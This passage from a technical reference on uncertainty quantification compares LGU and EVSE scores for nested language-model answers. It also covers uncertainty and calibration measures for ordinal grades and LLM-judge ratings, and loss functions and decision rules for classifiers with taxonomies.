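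LGU counts a vague answer as agreeing with a more specific one when the two are compatible. People often give a year when they know the day, because the year is enough, and a language model trained on human writing may do the same. In the BSkyB example, the three printed answers were all correct and differed only in detail. Their semantic entropy is 0.64, their EVSE is 0.45 and their LGU is zero, so LGU is the most accurate of the three measures here.

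EVSE rests on the view that a vague answer is a sign of partial ignorance. Someone who answers "1958" when asked for a date of birth may well not know the day. Dorst and Mandelkern's theory of guessing supports this view, since it implies that a guesser who is unsure among several specific answers often does better to give a broader one. If nine answers out of ten omit the day, an uncertainty score of zero is hard to defend, because the model would get the same score if it had given the full date all ten times.

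Which view is right depends partly on how much detail the user needs. For someone who wants only the year, the uncertainty should be zero because all ten answers agree on 1958, so EVSE is too high. For someone who wants the day, only one answer helps, so LGU is much too low. Neither method takes the required level of detail as an input. The procedure described earlier avoids both mistakes because it begins by naming that level.

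Even for the day, EVSE is an unreliable measure of ignorance, because its frame depends on which answers are sampled. If all ten answers are "1958", the year is a single element and EVSE is zero, although the model never gave a day. Changing one answer to "22 March 1958" splits the year into two elements and raises the score to 0.69, even though the model has given more information. The frame also puts the other 364 days of the year into one element. If each day had its own element, the score would be 5.62.

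LGU is just as sensitive to a single answer. Changing one of the nine "1958" answers to "19 May 1958" raises LGU from zero to 1.39, its maximum with two roots. The eight remaining "1958" answers count as full support for each date, so each date appears to have 90 per cent support even though the model gave it only once. For the same sample, Yager's measure gives a conflict of 0.02, and non-specificity is 0.88. These values describe the sample better because the model rarely gives a day, and so rarely contradicts itself about it.

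Neither Dong and colleagues nor Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues directly tested whether vague answers reflect ignorance or style. One test would be to take questions that the model answers sometimes vaguely and sometimes specifically, and ask them again with an explicit request for the day or the city. If its specific answers are wrong more often on questions it usually answered vaguely, vagueness is a sign of ignorance. If not, it is probably a matter of style.

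### Keeping a range instead of dividing the probability

LGU gives the whole probability of a vague answer to every root that entails it, and EVSE divides it equally. Both are assumptions about evidence that the sample does not contain. *Plausible reasoning from spatial observations* mentions alternatives to the pignistic probability for making decisions. Another possibility is to leave the vague answer's probability undivided and give each answer a range.

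*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) obtains a probability range for each answer by fine-tuning a model several times in different ways. Each version gives the answer a probability, and the lowest and highest are the answer's bounds. For open-ended questions, the probability of answers that the method never wrote out is added to the upper bounds but not the lower ones, so it can only make the system more cautious. The system commits to an answer if its lower bound exceeds the upper bound of every other answer. Otherwise, it returns every answer it cannot rule out. On multiple-choice questions, it committed to an answer 73 to 91 per cent of the time and was right in 89 to 98 per cent of those cases.

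The same rule works with belief and plausibility as the bounds. In the birthplace sample, Paris has the highest lower bound, 0.4. That rules out "elsewhere in Europe" (upper bound 0.1), but not Lyon (upper bound 0.6) or "elsewhere in France" (upper bound 0.4, a tie). The three remaining possibilities together make up France, the most specific answer that nearly all the samples support. Manchingal and colleagues do not apply their rule to nested answers this way. They group only answers with equivalent meanings, so "Paris" and "France" would remain separate candidates.

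### How well the two scores find wrong answers

Dong and colleagues tested LGU on eight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters: two versions each of Llama 2 and Falcon, and one each of Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma 2 and Qwen3. The questions came from four datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD, the biomedical set BioASQ, and Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches. The baselines included semantic entropy, kernel language entropy (KLE), several scores based on token probabilities, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Each model and dataset pair was scored on three measures (AUROC, AUARC and calibration error), giving 96 comparisons. LGU performed best in about half of them and had the best average rank.

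Its largest gain in AUROC over semantic entropy was 0.071, for Falcon-7b-instruct on Natural Questions, where it scored 0.752 and semantic entropy scored 0.681. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are about ±0.05, so they overlap even here. The difference could still be real, because both scores rank the same questions. An interval for the difference would be more informative, but Dong and colleagues do not report one.

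LGU's lead over KLE is much smaller, with average AUROC ranks of 1.54 and 1.63. In the version that counts answers instead of using the model's probabilities, KLE with the heat kernel had a higher AUROC than LGU in 29 of the 32 combinations, by 0.013 on average. A user who can see only the answers therefore has little reason to choose LGU for ranking questions, although LGU still beat semantic entropy by an average of 0.025.

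LGU's clearest advantage over KLE is in calibration. It had the lowest calibration error in 19 of 40 tests, which included two compressed versions of Llama 3. But Dong and colleagues converted scores to confidences by rescaling them within each test, from 0 for the most uncertain question to 1 for the least uncertain. A single question with an extreme score can change the confidence for all the others, so these results may not carry over to a new set of questions.

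Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested EVSE on ten models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 (7B and 13B), Falcon (7B and 40B) and Mistral 7B. They sampled five short answers to each of 500 questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. They compared EVSE with seven baselines, including semantic entropy, KLE and the unsampled probability on its own.

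| EVSE compared with | Higher AUROC | Average difference in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 37 of 40 | 0.018 |
| KLE | 33 of 40 | 0.012 |

The margin of error on each AUROC is roughly ±0.02 to ±0.05, so few individual differences mean much, and the evidence comes from their consistency. A binomial test, which calculates how likely so many wins would be if each comparison were a coin toss, gave p-values below 0.01 against all seven baselines. These p-values probably overstate the evidence, because the 40 comparisons are not independent. The same questions recur for all ten models, and several models are closely related. Among the 20 comparisons with instruction-tuned models, which are closer to what people use, the advantage over KLE was not significant.

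Both experiments used language models to judge which answers were correct, so any errors those judges made affect the results. No experiment has compared LGU and EVSE directly. Their published AUROCs can't be used to determine which is better, because they come from different prompts and different numbers of samples.

### How much of the gain comes from nesting

Dong and colleagues also report results for simpler versions of LGU, so its gain over semantic entropy can be split into three steps. The first drops every answer that a more specific one entails and takes the entropy of the remaining answers, the roots. The second adds the probability of the dropped answers to the roots, which gives IGE. The third multiplies IGE by the contradiction factor. The table shows how much each step adds to the AUROC of the counting version, averaged over the eight models.

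| Question set | Dropping vaguer answers | Adding their probability to the roots | Contradiction factor | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| SQuAD | 0.014 | 0.000 | 0.036 | 0.050 |
| BioASQ | 0.019 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.022 |
| Natural Questions | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.023 |

On BioASQ and Natural Questions, most of the gain comes from dropping the vaguer answers. On SQuAD, where LGU gains the most, over two thirds comes from the contradiction factor. Passing the probability of vague answers to the roots, the method's most distinctive step, adds almost nothing on any of the four datasets. The smaller figures are well within the margin of error, but the pattern suggests that most of the benefit would remain with a much simpler score that discards the vaguer answers, takes the entropy of the rest and raises it when they contradict each other.

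Dong and colleagues found that LGU's advantage over semantic entropy was larger where more questions had nested answers, with a correlation of 0.57. They take this as confirmation that the method exploits the logical structure, but the correlation could be high even if nesting itself contributed little. SQuAD has both the most nesting and the largest gains, and its gains come mainly from contradictions.

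For EVSE, no published test isolates nesting. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues kept the mass function and replaced the pignistic entropy with four other measures: those of Yager, Höhle and Nguyen, and non-specificity. EVSE did significantly better than each of them. They suggest that errors come from both kinds of uncertainty, so a score that covers both predicts errors better than one that covers mainly conflict or mainly vagueness. (They print the formula for non-specificity with a minus sign, which would make vague answers lower the score. This is presumably a misprint.)

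Comparing EVSE with Nguyen's measure comes closest to testing whether accounting for nesting helps, because Nguyen's measure uses the same masses but ignores which sets lie inside others. However, it also treats the unsampled probability as one more outcome, whereas EVSE spreads it over the whole frame. EVSE's advantage could therefore come from either difference.

EVSE's average gain over semantic entropy was 0.020 on the arithmetic problems in SVAMP, compared with 0.019 on Natural Questions, 0.019 on SQuAD and 0.015 on TriviaQA. If nesting were the main source of the gain, SVAMP should have shown the smallest improvement, because its answers are numbers, which usually either match or exclude each other, so nesting should be rare. Unsampled probability is a more likely source, though it isn't enough by itself, since EVSE had a higher AUROC than the unsampled probability alone in 33 of the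 40 comparisons. Removing only the entailment links from EVSE would show how much nesting contributes, and would not require new samples.

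## Answers on an ordered scale

Many questions ask for a grade, such as a star rating or the severity of an illness from 1 to 5. "Grade 2" and "grade 3" exclude each other, so the grades form a partition. But each grade also entails vaguer claims, since an illness of grade 3 is also at least grade 2. These vaguer claims form a nested chain, because "at least grade 3" entails "at least grade 2" just as "Paris" entails "France".

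A five-point scale has four such claims that can be in doubt, from "at least 2" to "at least 5". Each marks the threshold between two neighbouring grades, and the four yes-or-no answers together determine the grade. Two runs of a model that answer "2" and "3" disagree at one threshold, while runs that answer "1" and "5" disagree at all four.

Ranges fit the same scheme. "Grade 2 or 3" settles three of the four thresholds and leaves only "at least 3" open. A program can count this answer at the three thresholds it settles and set it aside at the fourth, so the vague rating doesn't need a cluster of its own. (Worked examples without a named source are again this reference's own arithmetic.)

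### Measuring spread on an ordered scale

Entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which grades have them. It is 0.69 if half the samples are 2 and half are 3, and also 0.69 if half are 1 and half are 5. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.25 in the first case and 4 in the second.

Another approach is to measure the uncertainty at each threshold and add up the results. If P is the probability that the answer is at least k, the measure at threshold k can be the binary entropy, −P ln P − (1 − P) ln(1 − P), or the binary variance, P(1 − P). The two sums appear in the table as threshold entropy and threshold variance.

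| Samples | Entropy | Variance | Threshold entropy | Threshold variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half 2, half 3 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Half 2, half 4 | 0.69 | 1 | 1.39 | 0.5 |
| Half 1, half 5 | 0.69 | 4 | 2.77 | 1 |
| One fifth on each grade | 1.61 | 2 | 2.35 | 0.8 |

When probability is split evenly between two grades, the threshold sums grow in proportion to the distance between the grades, while the variance grows with the square of that distance. Threshold variance is half the average distance between two randomly sampled answers.

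The birth date example, with nine answers in 1958 and one in 1961, shows why distance matters. The entropy over years was 0.33, but the threshold entropy is 0.98 because the answers disagree at three yearly thresholds. If the tenth answer were 1858, the entropy over years would still be 0.33, but the threshold entropy would be 32.5. Threshold entropy also depends on the unit, since a scale in months has twelve times as many thresholds as one in years. Values from different scales are comparable only after each is divided by its number of thresholds.

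The last two rows of the table are harder to rank by uncertainty. One is an even split between the extremes, and the other is an equal spread over all five grades. Haas and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty quantification in ordinal classification*, argue that the even split is more uncertain. In credit scoring, for example, a forecast split between "poor" and "excellent" risks a much costlier mistake than one split between "poor" and "fair". Their view draws on measures of consensus that social scientists developed for surveys, which are lowest when half the respondents choose each extreme. One of these measures, by Blair and Lacy, is equivalent to threshold variance after rescaling.

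Their argument assumes that the size of an error matters. With the equal spread, any guess is right 20 per cent of the time, but guessing 3 is wrong by 1.2 grades on average. With the split between extremes, guessing 1 or 5 is right half the time but wrong by 2 grades on average. A user who needs the exact grade is therefore worse off with the equal spread, and entropy ranks the two cases correctly for that user.

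### Separating two sources of uncertainty

The 2023 paper *Uncertainty-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning for Reliable Classification* had already used threshold entropy for disease stages. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (Haas and Hüllermeier, 2025) uses the threshold sums to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, while epistemic uncertainty can be reduced with more data or a better model. Separating the two requires several models trained for the same task.

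1. Average the models' probabilities and compute the threshold sum. This is the total uncertainty.
2. Compute the threshold sum for each model separately and average the results. This is the aleatoric part.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first. The difference is the epistemic part.

Suppose two models each give grades 2 and 4 a probability of one half. The total threshold entropy is 1.39, and all of it is aleatoric. If instead one model is certain of 2 and the other of 4, the total is still 1.39, but all of it is epistemic. The epistemic part measures disagreement between models, so it is zero when every model makes the same mistake. Repeated samples from one language model estimate a single distribution, so they can be used to estimate the total but not to split it into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

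Haas and Hüllermeier compared six scores on 23 tabular datasets with 3 to 10 ordered classes, using ensembles of ten gradient-boosted tree models. The scores were entropy, variance, the two threshold sums, and two sums over separate yes-or-no questions, one per class, about whether that class is correct. They measured error detection with the prediction rejection ratio, first counting all errors equally and then weighting each error by its distance from the correct class.

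Threshold variance did best overall when they pooled the total, aleatoric and epistemic scores and both ways of counting errors. The separate results are less clear-cut:

- When errors counted by distance, variance and both threshold sums did significantly better than the three scores that ignore order.
- When every wrong grade counted equally, the six scores did not differ significantly.
- For total uncertainty alone, which is what repeated sampling measures, they did not differ significantly either, although threshold variance had the best average rank.

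The pooled result probably overstates the evidence, because the total and aleatoric scores are nearly identical on most datasets. Ensembles of neural networks gave clearer differences in the same direction.

The dataset CMC, which has three classes, shows the trade-off well. The table gives the prediction rejection ratios for total uncertainty.

| Score | Every error counts equally | Errors count by distance |
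|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.359 | 0.217 |
| Threshold entropy | 0.300 | 0.288 |
| Threshold variance | 0.303 | 0.289 |
| Variance | 0.253 | 0.295 |

Entropy is the best measure here for finding wrong grades but the worst for finding grades far from the correct one, while variance is the reverse. The threshold sums are slightly worse than variance at finding distant grades but clearly better at finding exact errors, which is the compromise Haas and Hüllermeier intended.

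### The ranked probability score

The measures so far describe a forecast's spread without reference to the right answer. The ranked probability score (RPS), which Edward Epstein introduced in 1969, compares a forecast with the grade that turns out to be true. For K grades it is

RPS = Σ (F(k) − O(k))², for k from 1 to K − 1,

where F(k) is the forecast probability of "at most grade k", and O(k) is 1 if the true grade is at most k and 0 otherwise. Lower is better.

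Suppose the true grade is 3, so that O is 0, 0, 1, 1 at the four thresholds.

| Forecast | F at the four thresholds | Squared errors | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half 2, half 3 | 0, 0.5, 1, 1 | 0, 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Half 1, half 5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 each | 1.0 |

If a forecast's probabilities are right, its average RPS over many cases equals its threshold variance, so threshold variance is the error implied by the forecast's probabilities.

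Published versions of the score differ. *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (Haas, Killmaier and colleagues, 2026) divides by K − 1 to keep the score between 0 and 1, which would turn the two results into 0.0625 and 0.25. *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* (2013) describes Epstein's original version as running from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

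The RPS is strictly proper, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. The Brier score, the sum of squared errors over the separate grades, is also strictly proper but ignores order. If the true grade is 1, a forecast certain of 2 and a forecast certain of 5 both have a Brier score of 2, but their RPS values are 1 and 4. For this reason, *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) uses the RPS to judge the confidence labels that language models choose on an ordered scale from "low" to "very high".

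Proper scores can still disagree about which of two imperfect forecasts is better, as *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) points out in its case against the RPS. Suppose the true grade is 3. The first forecast gives 40 per cent to grade 3 and 30 per cent each to grades 1 and 5. The second gives 30 per cent to grade 3 and 35 per cent each to grades 2 and 4. The second has the better RPS (0.245 against 0.36), but the first has the better log loss (0.92 against 1.20), because log loss depends only on the probability given to the true grade. The choice of score again depends on whether a near miss has any value to the user.

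Haas, Killmaier and colleagues also use the RPS to produce ranges of grades. For each grade, their method computes the RPS that the forecast would receive if that grade were true, and it keeps the grades whose scores fall below a cut-off. It sets the cut-off on labelled examples so that the range contains the true grade at a chosen rate. The range never has gaps. For the forecast split between 1 and 5, all five grades have the same RPS, so the method keeps either all of them or none. Haas, Killmaier and colleagues defend including the middle grades with the example of doctors whose survival estimates for advanced melanoma fall into a pessimistic and an optimistic group. They argue that a range covering only the two extremes would understate the uncertainty.

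### Calibration at each threshold

For ordered answers, calibration should hold at every threshold. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) defines a forecast as threshold calibrated if, for every grade t and probability p, the correct answer is at most grade t in a fraction p of the cases where the forecast gives that outcome probability p.

Calibration for the top answer doesn't guarantee this. In one of their examples, a forecaster always gives three grades the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, while the grades occur with frequencies 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The top answer, grade 1, is right 40 per cent of the time, so the forecaster passes the usual check. But the forecast gives "at most grade 2" a probability of 0.7, when the grade is 1 or 2 in 90 per cent of cases. If grade 3 means that a patient needs urgent care, the forecast overstates that risk by a factor of three.

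Checking each grade separately isn't enough either. Another example from Resin and colleagues has four grades and four equally common forecasts, each of which gives a different grade 40 per cent and the other three 20 per cent. Each grade occurs 40 per cent of the time when its forecast probability is 40 per cent, and 20 per cent of the time when it is 20 per cent. Two of the forecasts give "at most grade 2" a probability of 60 per cent and the other two give it 40 per cent, but the claim is true half the time in every case. The forecasts contain no information about which half of the scale the answer is in, although they appear to.

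*Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (2025) advises drawing one calibration plot per threshold, so a five-point scale needs four plots.

Frequencies from a few samples fail the test even when the model's underlying probabilities are right. Resin and colleagues show that such frequencies are correct on average over all cases, but not over the cases that share a given forecast. For example, if "at least grade 3" has a true probability of 0.9, all ten samples support it 35 per cent of the time, giving an observed frequency of 100 per cent, which is too high.

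### How a training loss can distort the probabilities

Because near misses matter on an ordered scale, a model may be trained to keep its errors small. Haas and Hüllermeier show that this can make it overconfident. Suppose three grades are equally likely. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss (also called log loss), is lowest when the model assigns each grade a probability of one third. A loss that weights each grade's probability by its distance from the true grade is lowest when the model assigns all its probability to the middle grade.

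The expected loss is 1 for grade 1, 2/3 for grade 2 and 1 for grade 3. The honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.89, the average of these, while full certainty in grade 2 has only 0.67. Grade 2 is the best single guess under this loss, but a user who reads the model's output as a probability will think there is no doubt. The RPS avoids this problem because its expected value is lower for the honest forecast (0.44) than for the certain one (0.67).

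Haas and Hüllermeier also compared predictors trained with different losses on the 23 datasets. One loss was based on quadratic weighted kappa, a statistic for agreement between raters. Another was the squared earth mover's distance, which compares cumulative probabilities. The table gives averages, and lower is better for every measure except accuracy.

| Training loss | Accuracy | Mean absolute error | RPS | Calibration error |
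|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, neural network | 0.628 | 0.503 | 0.387 | 0.067 |
| Cross-entropy, CatBoost trees | 0.639 | 0.470 | 0.345 | 0.048 |
| Squared earth mover's distance | 0.635 | 0.471 | 0.335 | 0.017 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.595 | 0.537 | 0.409 | 0.070 |

Training with the squared earth mover's distance gave the best calibration, but the resulting uncertainty scores were worse at finding errors than those from predictors trained with cross-entropy. Haas and Hüllermeier's more plausible explanation is that ordinal losses push predictions towards a single peak and so hide cases where the evidence points to two distant grades. They also group the squared earth mover's distance with losses that give a model the wrong incentive, but that can't explain the result, because the formula they print for it is the ranked probability score (RPS), which is strictly proper.

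Whether a single peak is reasonable depends on where the grades come from. Haas and Hüllermeier use the statistician J. A. Anderson's distinction between grouped scales, which cut a continuous quantity such as age into bands, and assessed scales, on which someone gives a judgement. A single peak is plausible for an age estimate but less so for a judgement on which experts may divide into opposing groups. *Approximately Unimodal Likelihood Models for Ordinal Regression* (2025) reports that many real ordinal datasets include cases without a single peak, and that these cases bias models that always assume one. The assumption may still help when training data are scarce, according to *Unimodality-Promoting Regularized Learning for Ordinal Regression* (2026).

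### When language models give the ratings

Developers often use a language model as a judge to rate other models' answers. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings of each response and found that at least one in five ratings differed from the judge's most frequent one. The ratings also clustered near the top of the scale, so many responses tied.

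In *CORDIAL*, Wang, Wang and Halgamuge (2026) studied the probabilities behind such ratings by asking four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to infer star ratings from Amazon reviews and sentiment from video transcripts. On average, the models gave their most probable grade a probability of 0.92 to 0.96. But the main model, with 7 billion parameters, was right on only 66 to 75 per cent of the reviews and 32 per cent of the transcripts. Its star ratings also tended to be too low.

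A common remedy is to mix the model's probabilities with the overall frequency of each grade. Wang and colleagues prove that this can't correct an error of direction. Suppose a model is certain that a review has three stars, but it has four, as do 30 per cent of all reviews. If the model gets 80 per cent of the weight in the mix, four stars gets a probability of 6 per cent. Reducing the model's weight raises that figure, but never above the 30 per cent that one would assign without the model.

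The CORDIAL method has five parameters. They soften the model's confidence, shift its reading up or down, stretch or compress the scale, set the spread around the new position, and set the reading's weight relative to the overall frequencies. With 20 labelled music reviews, log loss was 1.34 for the raw model, 0.69 with softening alone and 0.47 with CORDIAL. Across all four models, CORDIAL had the lowest log loss of nine methods in 76 of 80 tests with 5 to 100 labels. With 20 labels, its RPS was only slightly better than that of a combination of standard methods, by 0.008 to 0.017. A more flexible method that ignores order overtook it once there were 500 to 2,000 labels.

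Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, correct a model judge's ratings by matching their ranks to those of human ratings. If a judge gives grade 3 or lower to 20 per cent of answers, and people give grade 2 or lower to 20 per cent, the method changes the judge's 3 to a 2. It reduced the median absolute error by 31 per cent, to 0.53 grades, in tests on five datasets with five-point scales, using judges that included GPT-5 and Kimi K3. It also brought the distribution of ratings closer to the human one than the other methods did.

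However, matching the overall distribution is a much weaker property than threshold calibration. A judge that gave grades at random, in the same proportions as people, would match it perfectly. Subasic and colleagues found that correction left the rank correlation with human ratings at about 0.49, so the judges were no better than before at telling good answers from bad ones. The published formula also can't correct inflation at the top of the scale, because it always maps the judge's highest grade to the highest grade people used. If a judge gives half of all answers a 5 and people give a 5 to only one in ten, all of the judge's 5s stay at 5.

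### When the grades are not equally spaced

Variance requires numbers, and numbering the grades from 1 to 5 assumes that every step is the same size. Haas and Hüllermeier call this assumption "highly disputable", although variance did well in their experiments. Suppose grade 5 means death and the other grades are degrees of illness. Probability split evenly between grades 1 and 3 has a variance of 1, and an even split between 4 and 5 has a variance of 0.25. If death is numbered 10 instead of 5, the variance of the second split rises to 9, making it larger than the first.

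The threshold sums don't use these numbers, but they have the same problem. Each threshold counts equally, so the step from grade 4 to death adds no more than the step from grade 1 to grade 2. Sources disagree about whether the RPS has this limitation. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) describes it as suited to grades that we can rank but whose differences we can't quantify. *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* holds that its penalty implies an interval scale, meaning one with equal steps. The second view is more accurate, because a forecast certain of the wrong grade scores one point for each step it is off.

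A simple solution is to multiply each threshold's term by a weight for the importance of that step. The RPS remains strictly proper as long as every weight is positive. If the step to death counts ten times as much as the others, the threshold variance is 2.5 for the split between 4 and 5 and 0.5 for the split between 1 and 3. The weights can come from the harm each kind of error would cause, or from the width of the bands on a grouped scale. A model can also learn the positions of the thresholds from data, as *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) does for graded human preferences. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) constructs proper scores for labels linked in a network, including labels arranged in a tree.

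Threshold calibration needs no weights. Resin and colleagues prove that it stays the same under any renumbering that preserves the order of the grades. The uncertainty at a single threshold doesn't depend on the spacing either, and sometimes only one threshold matters. If doctors treat an illness from grade 3 upwards, samples split evenly between grades 2 and 3 leave it completely uncertain whether to treat, while samples split between grades 3 and 5 all support treatment, even though those grades are twice as far apart.

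## Answers from a fixed taxonomy

Many systems choose answers from a fixed list, such as the species in a botanical catalogue or the diagnoses in the International Classification of Diseases. If the list comes with a tree of broader categories, each answer entails every category above it, so an NLI model isn't needed to find out which answers are nested.

Only the leaves of the tree, its most specific categories, compete with one another. They form a partition, so the probability of any broader category is the sum of the probabilities of the leaves under it. Suppose a classifier has to say where a composer was born, and its tree contains four cities. (Worked examples without a named source are this reference's own arithmetic.)

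| Node of the tree | Leaves under it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Rome | Rome | 0.40 |
| Paris | Paris | 0.35 |
| Lyon | Lyon | 0.25 |
| Milan | Milan | 0 |
| France | Paris, Lyon | 0.60 |
| Italy | Rome, Milan | 0.40 |
| Europe | All four | 1 |

The most probable city is in the less probable country, so the best answer depends on which mistakes matter most.

A language model that answers freely can also reply "France", which gives probability to a node that isn't a leaf. Adding probabilities up the tree still works if each node's total includes its own share. In the birthplace sample (Paris four times, France three, Lyon twice, Europe once), France gets 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.9, a total called "belief" in evidence theory. But the tree doesn't determine how to divide the 0.3 for "France" among the cities. A classifier that gives probabilities only to leaves avoids this problem, and most research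 on taxonomies concerns image classifiers of this kind.

### Training a classifier to make milder mistakes

Cross-entropy is −ln of the probability given to the right leaf. It doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is spread, so confusing Paris with Lyon gives the same loss as confusing Paris with Rome. In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) found that well-known image classifiers had become much more accurate over the years, but that their remaining mistakes were about as severe as before. They measured severity by the height in the tree of the lowest category that contains both the right answer and the wrong one. For Paris and Lyon this is France, at height 1, and for Paris and Rome it is Europe, at height 2.

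They proposed two ways to build the tree into the loss. Hierarchical cross-entropy (HXE) splits the probability of a leaf into steps down the tree, so that p(Paris) = p(France) × p(Paris | France), and gives each step its own weight:

HXE = −Σ λ ln p(node | parent), with λ = exp(−α × depth of the node).

If α is zero, this is ordinary cross-entropy. A larger α makes the broad distinctions near the top count for more than the fine ones near the leaves.

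Soft labels change the training target but not the loss function. When the correct answer is Paris, the target spreads probability over all the leaves instead of assigning it all to Paris. Each leaf's share is proportional to exp(−βd), where d is the severity of confusing that leaf with Paris, divided by the height of the tree. A smaller β gives more of the probability to the wrong leaves.

Bertinetto and colleagues tested both on the image collections tieredImageNet-H (608 classes in a tree of height 13) and iNaturalist'19 (1,010 species). The table shows the results for tieredImageNet-H.

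| Training | Wrong answers | Average severity per mistake | Average severity per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 31.6% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| HXE, α = 0.2 | 32.3% | 6.87 | 2.22 |
| HXE, α = 0.5 | 37.2% | 6.58 | 2.45 |
| Soft labels, β = 30 | 31.7% | 6.98 | 2.21 |
| Soft labels, β = 5 | 37.3% | 6.62 | 2.47 |

The stronger settings made the average mistake milder, but they also caused more mistakes. Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, pointed out that average severity can fall because a network adds mild mistakes to the severe ones it already makes. In the table, HXE with α = 0.5 made about 5.7 more mistakes per 100 images than cross-entropy, and its total severity was 25 points higher, or 4.4 points for each extra mistake. That is below cross-entropy's average of 6.97, so the average fell although the total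 rose. Karthik and colleagues also plotted mistakes by severity and found that the number of severe ones stayed roughly the same.

The milder settings had looked better on iNaturalist'19, where soft labels with β = 30 reduced severity per image from 1.07 to 1.03 with no loss of accuracy. When Karthik and colleagues repeated the test with better image preprocessing, which made all the networks more accurate, this advantage disappeared, with severity at 0.98 for soft labels and 0.96 for cross-entropy.

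### Taking costs into account at the moment of decision

Karthik and colleagues recommended training with ordinary cross-entropy and using the tree only to choose the answer. Their rule, an old one from decision theory, picks the leaf with the lowest expected severity. In the four-city example, "Rome" has an expected severity of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, because the other 60 per cent of the probability is in France. "Paris" has 0.25 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.05. The rule therefore picks "Paris", although Rome is more probable.

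The rule never changes an answer whose probability exceeds one half. Suppose the lowest category shared by the most probable leaf and some other leaf has height h. Leaves outside that category add the same amount to the expected severity of both. Leaves inside it add at least h times the top leaf's probability to the other leaf's expected severity, and at most h times the remaining probability to the top leaf's. If the top leaf has more than half the probability, its expected severity is therefore lower.

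Image classifiers often give their first choice more than half of the probability, so the rule reduced severity per image only marginally. It affected the order of the lower-ranked alternatives much more, which matters when a user sees several suggestions. It clearly beat the hierarchical losses on this ordering, and accuracy barely fell.

It also leaves the probabilities unchanged. The next table shows the expected calibration error that Karthik and colleagues measured after temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all of a network's raw scores by one number chosen on separate data.

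| Training | tieredImageNet-H | iNaturalist'19 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| HXE, α = 0.2 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| HXE, α = 0.6 | 3.3% | 5.2% |
| Soft labels, β = 15 | 4.8% | 16.6% |
| Soft labels, β = 4 | 11.1% | 11.5% |

### Which losses preserve the true probabilities

The large difference between soft labels and HXE has a mathematical explanation. A loss encourages a network to output the true probabilities only if those probabilities minimise the expected loss. Some losses for ordered scales also fail to meet this condition.

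A network trained on soft labels minimises its expected loss by reporting the average of the softened targets, which is a smeared version of the true probabilities. In the four-city tree with β = 4, a network that is certain the answer is Paris minimises its loss by reporting 0.85 for Paris, 0.12 for Lyon and 0.016 for each Italian city. The smearing gets worse as the number of classes grows. On tieredImageNet-H with β = 4, each of the 607 wrong classes gets at least exp(−4), or 0.018, times the weight of the right one, so the right class gets at most 1/(1 + 607 × 0.018), about 8 per cent. A network that matches these targets is never more than about 8 per cent confident, even when it is nearly always right, which explains why Karthik and colleagues measured a calibration error of 57 per cent before temperature scaling. Someone who knows β and the tree could reverse the smearing exactly,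 but this would magnify any errors in the network's output.

HXE passes the test if siblings, the nodes directly under the same parent, carry equal weight. At each branching of the tree, the expected loss depends only on how the network divides the parent's probability among the children. A weight that all the children share multiplies the whole expression, so it doesn't change which division minimises the loss. Bertinetto and colleagues' weights depend only on depth, which siblings share, so the true probabilities minimise the expected HXE for any α. Unequal sibling weights would distort the reported probabilities. If Paris and Lyon were equally likely but Paris had twice the weight, the network would minimise its expected loss by reporting two thirds for Paris and one third for Lyon.

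The calibration error of HXE at high α must therefore come from training, not from the loss's minimum. With α = 0.5 and 13 levels, a distinction at the top of the tree counts about 400 times as much as one at the bottom, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn the fine distinctions well. Even a network that learned the true probabilities perfectly would give the same most probable answer with HXE as with cross-entropy, so a user who cares about severity would still need a different decision rule.

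### What followed

*Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) lists several later approaches. Some networks have separate outputs for broad and fine categories, with a penalty when the two disagree. Another approach trains one network on broad labels and one on fine labels, and uses the first to correct the second. Measurement remains a problem because, according to *Hier-COS* (2025), scores based on the lowest shared category are hard to interpret and to compare between trees.

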